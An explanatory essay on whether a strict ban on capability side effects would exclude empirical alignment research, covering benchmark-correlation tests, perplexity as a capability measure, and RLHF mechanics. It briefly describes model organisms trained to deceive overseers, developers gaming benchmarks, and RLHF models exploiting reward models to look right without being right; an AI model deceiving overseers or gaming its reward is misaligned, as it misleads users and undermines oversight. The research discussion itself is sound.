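# Which empirical alignment research a strict rule against capability externalities would exclude

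## The rule and where it came from

A capability externality is a gain in the general abilities of AI systems that is a side effect of work meant to make them safer. Since 2022, some AI safety researchers have argued that their field should minimize these side effects. A strict rule would go further than the published proposals and reject any safety project expected to raise general capabilities at all, however large its safety benefit. The difference matters because much empirical safety research now involves training, testing or studying the internals of very capable models, and a strict rule could exclude much of it.

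### How a language model is made

Most of this research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units with an adjustable number, called a weight, on each connection. The model gets its skills from training, not from hand-written instructions. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with a target and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.

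The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. In post-training, developers shape the model for use. They may train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning). They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from human judgements, usually through a second model that has learned to predict what people would prefer. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers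 can reward correctness directly.

For about a decade, most gains in ability came from bigger training runs. Since January 2025, according to the same report, they have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on a problem. Developers also use post-training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests or admit uncertainty. This makes safety and capabilities work hard to keep apart, because both now involve the same stage of the process and many of the same tools.

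### What alignment research is

Alignment research is the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what their makers or users intend. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the usual definition covers a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists can't yet say what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice most of the field pursues the more modest aim of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

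Under that working definition, a coding assistant that deletes the wrong folder has not behaved as intended, whether it disregarded the user's wishes or was not capable enough to predict what the command would do. Greater capability would fix the second fault, so a researcher can make real progress on "behaves as intended" by making the model smarter. The rule grew out of a dispute over whether that kind of progress should count as safety.

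### Why a smarter model has a mixed effect on risk

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the word to safety research. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) In their example, a researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety metric. The researcher could build model B, which improves only safety, or model C, which improves both safety and general ability. Judged by the safety metric alone, both are successes. Model C's gain in general ability is the capability externality, which the safety metric doesn't measure.

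Hendrycks and Mazeika see both benefits and risks in that extra ability. A more intelligent model can avoid more failures, but it can also do more damage, by itself or in the hands of a malicious user. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page of study notes from an online AI safety textbook, gives the example of a more capable language model, which is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people because it reasons better. This reflects an old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable and rigorous without being honest or kind, so intelligence alone does not guarantee good conduct.

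Safety and capabilities research affect each other. Pre-training made models more accurate and improved several measures of robustness, meaning how well a model performs on unusual or hostile inputs. Planning over longer periods lets a system reach harder goals, and might also make it more careful about irreversible steps. Work on safety goals can also improve capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of truthfulness, which they split into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record warrants) and honesty (asserting only what one believes). Because AI research as a whole already pursues accuracy, they advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty.

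Two years later, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks and Mazeika, compared AI with ordinary computing in *Safetywashing*. Engineers can usually tell a faster computer from a more secure one. If speed and security were as closely linked as capability and safety are in AI, a company could present mere speed-ups as security research. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean the equivalent practice in AI, presenting capability gains as safety research.

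The rule's scope depends on what counts as a general capability. The term covers abilities that help on most tasks, as opposed to skill in one narrow application such as climate modelling. Hendrycks and Mazeika list reasoning, planning, researching and making sequences of decisions; prediction, classification and estimating the state of the world; generating content and compressing data; optimisation, efficiency and scalability; and supervised and self-supervised learning. They also include carrying out clear instructions, helpfulness, informativeness, open-ended goals, access to the internet, recursive self-improvement (in which an AI system improves its own ability to improve itself) and "similar capabilities".

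That list is broad enough to include carrying out clear instructions, which is close to what many people mean by alignment. On a literal reading, a researcher who gets a model to follow its user's instructions more faithfully has advanced general capabilities, whatever the purpose.

### Differential progress

The rule rests on an older idea that is not specific to AI. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress* entry, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up technologies that lower the risk of catastrophe and holding back those that raise it, as an alternative to slowing down technology as a whole. Differential progress generalises that proposal.

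In safety research, "differential progress" has the narrower meaning of improving safety by more than it would have improved anyway as systems became more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, the task of noticing when an input is unlike what a model met in training. They plotted image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and by their skill at spotting anomalies. The two tend to rise together, so someone who builds a more accurate classifier also gets a better anomaly detector, but this only follows the existing trend. Differential progress means detecting anomalies better than the trend predicts for a given accuracy, and their plot includes methods that do so with little or no gain in accuracy.

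Under this definition, a project makes differential progress when ΔS is greater than d(ΔC), where ΔS is the safety it adds, ΔC is the general capability it adds, and d(ΔC) is the safety that would normally come with that much extra capability. A project with a sizeable ΔC can therefore pass if its ΔS is big enough.

### From reporting side effects to avoiding them

The 2022 proposals form a ladder, from a duty to report side effects up to a policy of avoiding them.

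At a minimum, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure and report separately how much a method improves its safety goal and how it affects measures of general ability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. Without the second measurement, readers can learn little about total risk from a safety result.

Next they suggest that researchers improve the balance between safety and capabilities, or "so to speak, improve a safety-capabilities ratio". They give no formula for this ratio, but the idea is the same as in the inequality above, that a project should leave safety further ahead than the default trend would have.

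The minimal-externalities standard, suggested for researchers who want to be "even more precautionary", is that safety work should aim to avoid general capabilities externalities. Its practical advantage is that researchers don't have to estimate the default trend or settle whether smarter models are, on balance, safer. If ΔC is close to zero, so is d(ΔC), and any real safety gain counts as differential progress.

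Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, then an undergraduate on leave from Yale, turned this cautious version into a general policy in essays from the same year. They argued that safety researchers should avoid raising capabilities as far as possible, leave that work to the rest of the machine-learning field, and use measurements rather than intuition to show that they had avoided it. They took this position partly because they hoped to draw many more machine-learning researchers into safety, and they thought that safety work that also advanced capabilities could not safely grow to that size.

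One obvious objection to the rule is that some long-term safety problems can't be studied until models are more capable, so safety researchers must help make them so. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that plenty of important and neglected problems needed no such help, and that safety researchers could wait for others to supply the capabilities and then use them. They were right that others would supply them. They wrote in the months before ChatGPT appeared, and the industry has since produced far stronger models without needing safety researchers' help. But outside researchers cannot study a model that only its developer can run, and Casper and colleagues point out that developers now use their most capable systems internally first, without external oversight.

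Hendrycks and Mazeika also rejected the argument that a team with pure motives should race to build powerful AI before anyone else. They doubted that any team could count on keeping such a lead, and thought the same resources might reduce risk more if put into safety research.

Even so, Hendrycks and Woodside granted that a capability advance might sometimes be worth making for a differential gain in safety. They wrote that there would be more reason to accept the side effects if safety research could no longer progress without raising capabilities. They saw no such need in 2022, and thought it neither cautious nor necessary to spend years on general capabilities in order to begin work on a safety problem.

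Hendrycks and Mazeika left room for judgment in applying the rule. Their "X-Risk Sheet" is a questionnaire for assessing a paper's effect on existential risk. It includes their list of general capabilities as a yes-or-no question, and they state in the instructions that no single answer is decisive. One completed sheet covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of text-based games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, which both of them had helped to build. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team had modified a widely used software library so that it generated text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. According to the sheet, this "contributes to general capabilities research", but the box for general capabilities is unticked, on the grounds that other tools offered similar speed-ups and the marginal effect was low.

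That is a sensible judgement, and it is incompatible with a rule that allows no exceptions.

### The strict rule

The strict rule is the top version on the ladder, with every qualification removed. "Aim to avoid" becomes "reject", "minimal" becomes "none", and the exception for a future impasse disappears. In the notation above, a project fails if its expected ΔC is greater than zero, whatever its ΔS. A method that halved the rate at which models deceive their users would fail if it was also expected to raise reasoning scores by a single point, while a project with no safety benefit would pass as long as it was not expected to improve capabilities.

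No one cited above states the rule in this form. Ren and colleagues come closest when they define AI safety as a set of research goals "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements", but that defines a field and does not forbid every project with a measurable side effect. Casper and colleagues use an even looser standard. They borrow the word "safetywashing" for work that provides no *net* value for safety, which would allow a project with a large externality if its safety benefit were larger.

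The strict version is still worth examining because it shows what the qualifications are for. Any project that improves safety and passes the strict rule will also pass the softer standards. If a valuable project fails the strict rule, it needs an exception, and someone has to say what the exception is and who may invoke it.

### Six hard cases

Some safety research passes the rule with little dispute. One example is adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on inputs designed to fool it. It made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, and they took considerably more compute to train. But in their sheet on the method, Hendrycks and Mazeika mention other work in which adversarial training improved language models.

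Six programmes are harder to classify. They need capable models, and their results could plausibly help make models more capable. They also produce decision-relevant research, meaning research whose results could change a choice about how to train, release, restrict or regulate AI systems.

Preference learning trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, most often through RLHF. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that users prefer smarter models. Training a model to satisfy users may therefore make it more capable.

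Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided, for instance by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. Casper and colleagues include it among their research priorities but warn that developers could use it to push capabilities beyond what humans can monitor.

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have a misaligned trait, such as a habit of deceiving their overseers, so that they can study the trait under controlled conditions. The name comes from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice. It is unclear whether a recipe for producing bad behaviour adds to *general* capabilities or is a different kind of hazard.

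Frontier evaluations measure what the most capable current models can do, including whether they could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Companies base release decisions on the results. A published test also gives developers a target, and Casper and colleagues write that the field regularly introduces, improves on, games and saturates new capability benchmarks.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internals to learn how it represents concepts and produces its outputs. In large models, this work might reveal deception that isn't visible in the output text, and it might equally show engineers where the model wastes computation.

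The last programme uses AI systems to do alignment research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper on tracking the automation of AI research, raises the possibility that automation speeds up both capabilities and safety work, but speeds up safety less because progress in it is harder to measure. The strict rule applies directly to this programme because "researching" is on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of general capabilities. Any project that makes a model better at alignment research by making it a better researcher therefore raises a general capability by definition.

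## Three ways to test a project for capability externalities

To apply the strict rule, someone has to find out whether a project raises general capabilities. There are three ways to try. The method test is to apply a safety method to a model and measure whether the model's scores on general capability benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) go up. The correlation test is to check, across many models, whether scores on a safety benchmark rise and fall with general capabilities. The acceleration test is to assess whether the research brings more powerful AI sooner by any route, including investment and product value. The three tests can give different results for the same project.

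### The method test

The method test compares a model's scores with and without the safety method, both on the safety goal and on a stand-in for general ability, such as ImageNet accuracy. ΔC is the capability score with the method minus the score without it. The minimal-externalities standard requires ΔC to be close to zero, while the strict rule allows no expected rise in the capability score.

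Anomaly detection is the standard example. A detector scores each input by how strange it looks, and researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous input a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

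Hendrycks and Mazeika used AUROC in the plot of ImageNet classifiers described earlier, where it tends to rise with accuracy. Training a more accurate classifier only moves it along that trend line, whereas a better way to spot anomalies raises AUROC at the same accuracy. If the trend holds, greater accuracy alone can raise AUROC only to about 88%, so even a classifier that never mislabelled a test picture would rank an ordinary input as stranger than an anomalous one about 12 times in 100.

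Much work on anomaly detection passes the method test automatically because it changes only how the anomaly score is computed from what the classifier already produces. The classifier's weights stay the same, so its accuracy cannot change and ΔC is exactly zero.

Benchmark scores for methods that alter the weights are subject to sampling error, which is a problem for a rule with no tolerance. Suppose a model answers about 70% of questions correctly on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point rise could easily be luck. A method with no effect will produce a slightly higher score about half the time, so a reviewer who took the scores literally would reject about half of all harmless methods. In practice even the strict rule needs a margin, and whoever sets it decides how much capability gain to overlook.

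The result also depends on the model and the benchmark. Adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures but improved some language models, so it would pass the test on the image classifiers and fail on those language models. Hendrycks has accepted that such findings can change. He wrote that if work on adversarial robustness ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up in large numbers and safety researchers should move to other problems.

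Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure whether their method "can be used to increase general capabilities", which is broader than whether it did so in their own experiment. Someone else might combine the method with a larger model or a different training set and get a gain that the first team never saw. A before-and-after comparison can rule out an effect only in the tested setup. Researchers also can't make this comparison when a project produces no method, as with a new evaluation or a study of how an existing model behaves.

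### The correlation test

Ren and colleagues designed their test for benchmarks. They used three steps to check whether a developer could raise a supposed safety score just by training a more capable model.

Ren and colleagues began with a table of results, which they call the benchmark matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. The 12 benchmarks included MMLU (academic and professional knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exam questions) and HellaSwag (common-sense sentence completion). The main analysis used 26 chat models. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate the others.

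Next they reduced each row to a single number. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. If *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight on that benchmark, then

capabilities score of model *i* = *B*ᵢ₁*w*₁ + *B*ᵢ₂*w*₂ + … + *B*ᵢ₁₂*w*₁₂

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which means that a model that does well on one capability benchmark tends to do well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, a large open model of the time, scored 4.85, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

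Finally they compared the capabilities scores with the models' scores on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. This measure ignores the sizes of the scores and looks only at the order. With *n* models and no ties, it equals

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from 1, when the two orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

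Suppose five models rank 1 to 5 by capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety benchmark. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 (ignoring signs), their squares add up to 4, and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The safety benchmark puts the models in nearly the same order as capability does. Now suppose the safety ranks are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The squared differences are 4, 9, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 26, and the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Capability is now a weak predictor of the safety score, and more capable models tend to score slightly lower.

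Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.8 becomes 80%. They treat anything below 40% as low. As an example of a high correlation, they cite the 81.5% between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark near that level is about as closely tied to capability as another capability benchmark.

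As a check, they repeated the comparison using each model's training compute, where they could find or estimate it. The table gives their main results, all for 2024 chat models. They reversed scales where necessary so that a higher score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference for a model's answers | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
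| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Hard questions used in scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) | Three attack sets | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |
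| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP, three sets | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |
| Calibration on MMLU | Brier score | 95.5% (with accuracy) | not reported |
| | RMS calibration error | 20.1% (with accuracy) | not reported |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. A developer could improve its scores on preference, truthfulness and moral knowledge by spending more on training, without doing what most people would call safety work. Some safety scores fell as capability rose. More capable chat models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

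The study's most useful finding is probably that benchmarks on similar topics often gave opposite results. ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, tracks capability closely. MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether a model seeks power and does harm while playing text-based games, had a correlation of −49.9% with capability. Within robustness, an older set of tricky language questions correlated with capability at 81.5%, whereas resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability. There were plausible arguments in advance for treating each pair alike. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the correlation and distrust their intuitions about which topics are "really" safety.

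The two calibration measures show how much can turn on a formula. A well-calibrated model that claims 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. RMS calibration error measures how far the claims are from the record. The Brier score, in the form relevant here, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It splits into two parts:

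Brier score = (calibration error)² + refinement

The refinement term is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's actual rate of correct answers at each level of confidence. It shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model that always states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time is worse calibrated, but it gets a better (lower) Brier score of 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10 because it is more accurate.

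A researcher comparing two calibration techniques on a single model, with accuracy unchanged, could use either measure, but problems arise when people compare different models. This shows the main limit of the correlation test, which is that a correlation across models describes a benchmark and does not show that a given method makes any model more capable. Suppose a team trains a model to stop repeating a few dozen popular myths, and its TruthfulQA score rises while its mathematics and reasoning scores stay the same. The project passes the method test, although TruthfulQA has a capabilities correlation of 81.2%. Conversely, a team might make a model harder to jailbreak with a technique that also improves its reasoning, and the low capabilities correlation of jailbreak benchmarks would not reveal the gain.

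Ren and colleagues know about the first of these cases. They say that the norm of holding the model constant when evaluating a safety method is common in anomaly detection, but they doubt that it lasts elsewhere. In research on image corruptions, early researchers used metrics that controlled for capability, and later ones drifted away from them. Once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers are under pressure to raise their scores in the easiest way, which is often to use a better model. This is a good reason to design benchmarks on which more capable models don't automatically score higher, but a much weaker reason to reject a particular project, because it concerns what other people may later do with the project's benchmark.

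The study's sample is also small, at 26 models. The bias benchmark CrowS-Pairs had a measured correlation of 28.5%, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from roughly −10% to 60% by the usual approximation. That range assumes the models are independent of one another, and many of them came from the same few developers. The very high and very low correlations are reliable enough, but the 40% line is not a sound basis for a prohibition.

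The correlations can also change over time. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older robustness benchmarks measured something distinct from general performance in earlier models but later became hard to tell apart from it, and they recommend checking again as training techniques change. They computed no correlations for interpretability or hidden backdoors because those fields had no well-established benchmarks.

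### The acceleration test

A project fails the acceleration test if AI would reach some given level of ability sooner with the project than if nobody did it. This test counts effects that the other two leave out. For example, a safety technique might make an unreliable system reliable enough to sell, the developer might spend the revenue on more chips, and a rival might respond by spending more. All of this could happen without changing the model's benchmark scores.

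Hendrycks and Paul Christiano discussed whether it should count not long after the release of ChatGPT. Christiano, an alignment researcher whose early work helped establish RLHF, pointed out that unreliability is a major obstacle to using machine learning in practice. Any robustness research that improves real systems therefore makes AI products more valuable. He thought the same was true of honesty, since a company like Google could hardly deploy a system that confidently stated falsehoods. Much good safety work is worth money because it solves problems that people already have.

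Hendrycks replied that making a system more valuable is not the same as making it more generally capable. Abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction make a system more intelligent across most tasks, while honesty and aversion to power make it more trustworthy, which may well help it sell without making it smarter. He conceded that safe systems are more likely to be deployed and that this could hasten dangerous AI, but he thought the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also said that he focused on general capabilities partly because researchers can measure them.

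Hendrycks also argued against counting every route to acceleration. Any public discussion of catastrophic risk draws attention to AI, and some of that attention leads to investment, so a strict acceleration test would rule out warnings about AI as well as research on it. He thought this made the strict test too broad, which seems right.

It would be a mistake to cast Christiano as the defender of the acceleration test. He objected to stretching "capabilities" to cover anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, which he found a fuzzy definition, and he thought that safety researchers worried too much about such side effects in general. His point was that a researcher who does worry about them can't claim that robustness and honesty are free of them. Both men would have let most of this work go ahead, Hendrycks because commercial value is not capability and Christiano because the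 acceleration is small next to the benefit. (Estimates of its size belong with the looser alternatives to the rule.)

Hendrycks's distinction is sound for honesty but weaker elsewhere. His list of general capabilities includes helpfulness, informativeness and carrying out clear instructions, which together come close to describing what customers want from a chatbot, so using the list brings commercial value back into the test.

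The acceleration test is more lenient than the method test in one respect, because it depends on a project's effect on the world. A technique that raises a model's scores does not bring more powerful AI any sooner if every leading developer already has something better. That was roughly the reasoning behind the unticked box for the Jiminy Cricket project. The argument is reasonable but dangerously easy to make, since nearly any researcher can say that somebody else would have done the same work.

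### One project, several answers

Suppose a team trains a chatbot to state its confidence accurately, so that users know when to check an answer. The training does not change the chatbot's MMLU accuracy or reasoning scores, so the project passes the method test.

The correlation test can give different results for the same chatbot, depending on which measure the team reports. The project looks like safety work if the team reports RMS calibration error, which has a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, but it looks like capabilities work labeled as safety work if the team reports the Brier score, which has a 95.5% correlation.

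Then a hospital that had refused to use the chatbot adopts it because doctors can now see which answers are unreliable. Other customers follow, and the developer spends the revenue on a larger training run. If investment counts as acceleration, the project fails the acceleration test because its safety method worked.

Conversely, suppose a university group finds a way to make a small open model resist jailbreaks, and the model's mathematics score also rises by three points across repeated runs. The project fails the method test under the strict rule. It passes the correlation test because the project's jailbreak benchmark has a low or negative correlation with capability. If larger developers already use stronger techniques, the project probably doesn't bring powerful AI any closer either.

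The strict rule therefore has no definite scope until someone specifies a test. The method test fits the rule's wording best, since the rule concerns what a project does to general capabilities, and a correlation across other people's models is at most indirect evidence of that. The acceleration test better fits the worry behind the rule, but researchers can't carry it out, and a strict version would allow very little alignment research.

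### The dispute over perplexity

All three tests need a way to measure general capability, and in late 2026 the leading laboratories were arguing over how to do it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could compare with one another and use as a basis for shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values meaning better prediction. The model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69 (using natural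 logarithms) and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a system to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a week later, makes the broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

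These limits would apply to whole models, and nobody in the debate proposed using perplexity to vet safety projects. But perplexity could help the method test detect gains that benchmarks miss. Once a model answers nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, a safety method could raise its general capabilities without changing its score. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

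Perplexity also picks up changes that simpler measures miss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, examined OpenAI's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. In those figures, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A tally of training compute could miss part of such a change, because developers also learn to get more out of the same computation. For this reason, one METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity to compute, but doubted that it was exactly the right metric.

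Comparisons between companies are harder. OpenAI measured its models on held-out text from its own codebase, which other developers presumably can't use. Developers also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…*, noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token is then easier to predict, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would remove that distortion.

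Better prediction in this sense doesn't always mean more right answers, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes when the two diverge and finds that a model that becomes more confident must also become sufficiently more accurate, or its perplexity will get worse. Consider two models answering yes-or-no questions. One is right 90% of the time and always 99.9% confident. The other is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident. Their perplexities are about 2.0 and 1.65, so choosing the model with lower perplexity means choosing the less accurate one. The first model's perplexity is higher because it is so confident when it is wrong.

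The most serious objection here came from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training and teaches models much of what they can do in science and programming. Lorica reports that Anthropic saw two further problems with limiting pre-training. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could find better ways to train models in the meantime.

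Kaplan's figures include several OpenAI models with almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. To compare their abilities, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this kind of index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, using a statistical method that places models and tests on a common scale of difficulty even when some results are missing. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

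The evidence on the two sides is compatible. Over several generations, loss and ability have improved together, so loss is a good measure for comparisons across models. Between GPT-4o and o3, loss barely changed while ability rose a great deal, so it can be a very poor measure of what one technique does to one model. The correlation test and the method test differ in the same way. This difference matters for alignment research because RLHF and many other safety methods are part of post-training. If capability were measured by pre-training loss, any project that altered only post-training would have a ΔC of zero by construction, and it would pass the strict rule however much more capable it made the finished model.

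The strict rule requires less precise measurement than the softer proposals do, because it depends only on the direction of a change in capabilities. Computing a safety-capabilities ratio also requires the size of the change, which benchmark scores measure poorly. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors and a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them, but the scores alone don't show which is the bigger gain in ability. Even the direction can depend on the measure used. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 was clearly better than o3's, but its score of 137 on Anthropic's index was clearly worse than o3's.

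## Preference learning: training on human judgements

RLHF began as alignment research and became a standard step in building commercial chatbots, so people have argued about its side effects for longer than about those of the other five programmes. It relies on the fact that most people can say which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request.

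### From comparisons to rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Next, contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

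The reward model gives each answer a single number, *r*. It learns these numbers on the assumption that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. Turned round, the formula gives the reward gap that fits an observed preference:

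*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose answers A and B both address the user's request, but A is more competent, and raters choose it 80% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% rate is realistic, because two raters who each pick A 80% of the time will agree on 68% of comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²), which is close to the roughly 73% agreement among the InstructGPT contractors.

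The number *r* doesn't show why raters preferred A. Suppose they also choose the more candid of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.41. If the two effects simply add, a competent answer with a little bluffing scores 0.98 higher than a candid but weaker one, and raters will choose it about 73% of the time. Competence and good intent both add to the score that reinforcement learning increases, so training picks up the preference for smarter models that Hendrycks and Mazeika warned about.

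The reinforcement learning step includes a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far. It maximises the average of

*r*(answer) − β ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

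Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and the reward gap between the right and wrong answers is 1.39. If β is 1, the odds of a right answer rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. If β is 0.5, the odds rise to 16:1 and accuracy to 94%. The method test would record a large gain in capability, even though the model could already produce the right answer and has learned no new facts.

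That gain depends on raters recognising the right answer. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check". It favours answers raters tend to like, which is only a proxy for solving the problem, and a model trained against it for too long learns to exploit the difference. Where raters can't tell right from wrong, RLHF rewards the answer that looks right. The model becomes more convincing without becoming more capable, which is bad for safety but would help the project pass the strict rule.

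Later methods simplify the procedure. According to *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and another variant needs only a label marking a single output as desirable or not. Neither method changes what raters prefer, so training on their judgements will still favour competence.

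### InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and took most of its prompts from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The team trained language models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), and used reward models with 6 billion parameters to score all three.

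In the best-known result, raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. With both models at 175 billion, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. On the reward scale above, the prompt alone cut the gap from 1.73 to 0.90, or by nearly half. Much of what RLHF added was therefore access to abilities that a skilled user could already reach by prompting.

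Raters' preference for the small model also complicates the claim that people prefer smarter models. With less than a hundredth of the parameters, it was surely not the more knowledgeable of the two. Raters liked it because it did what they asked. But Hendrycks and Mazeika's list includes carrying out clear instructions, so by that list the same result is evidence of a very large externality.

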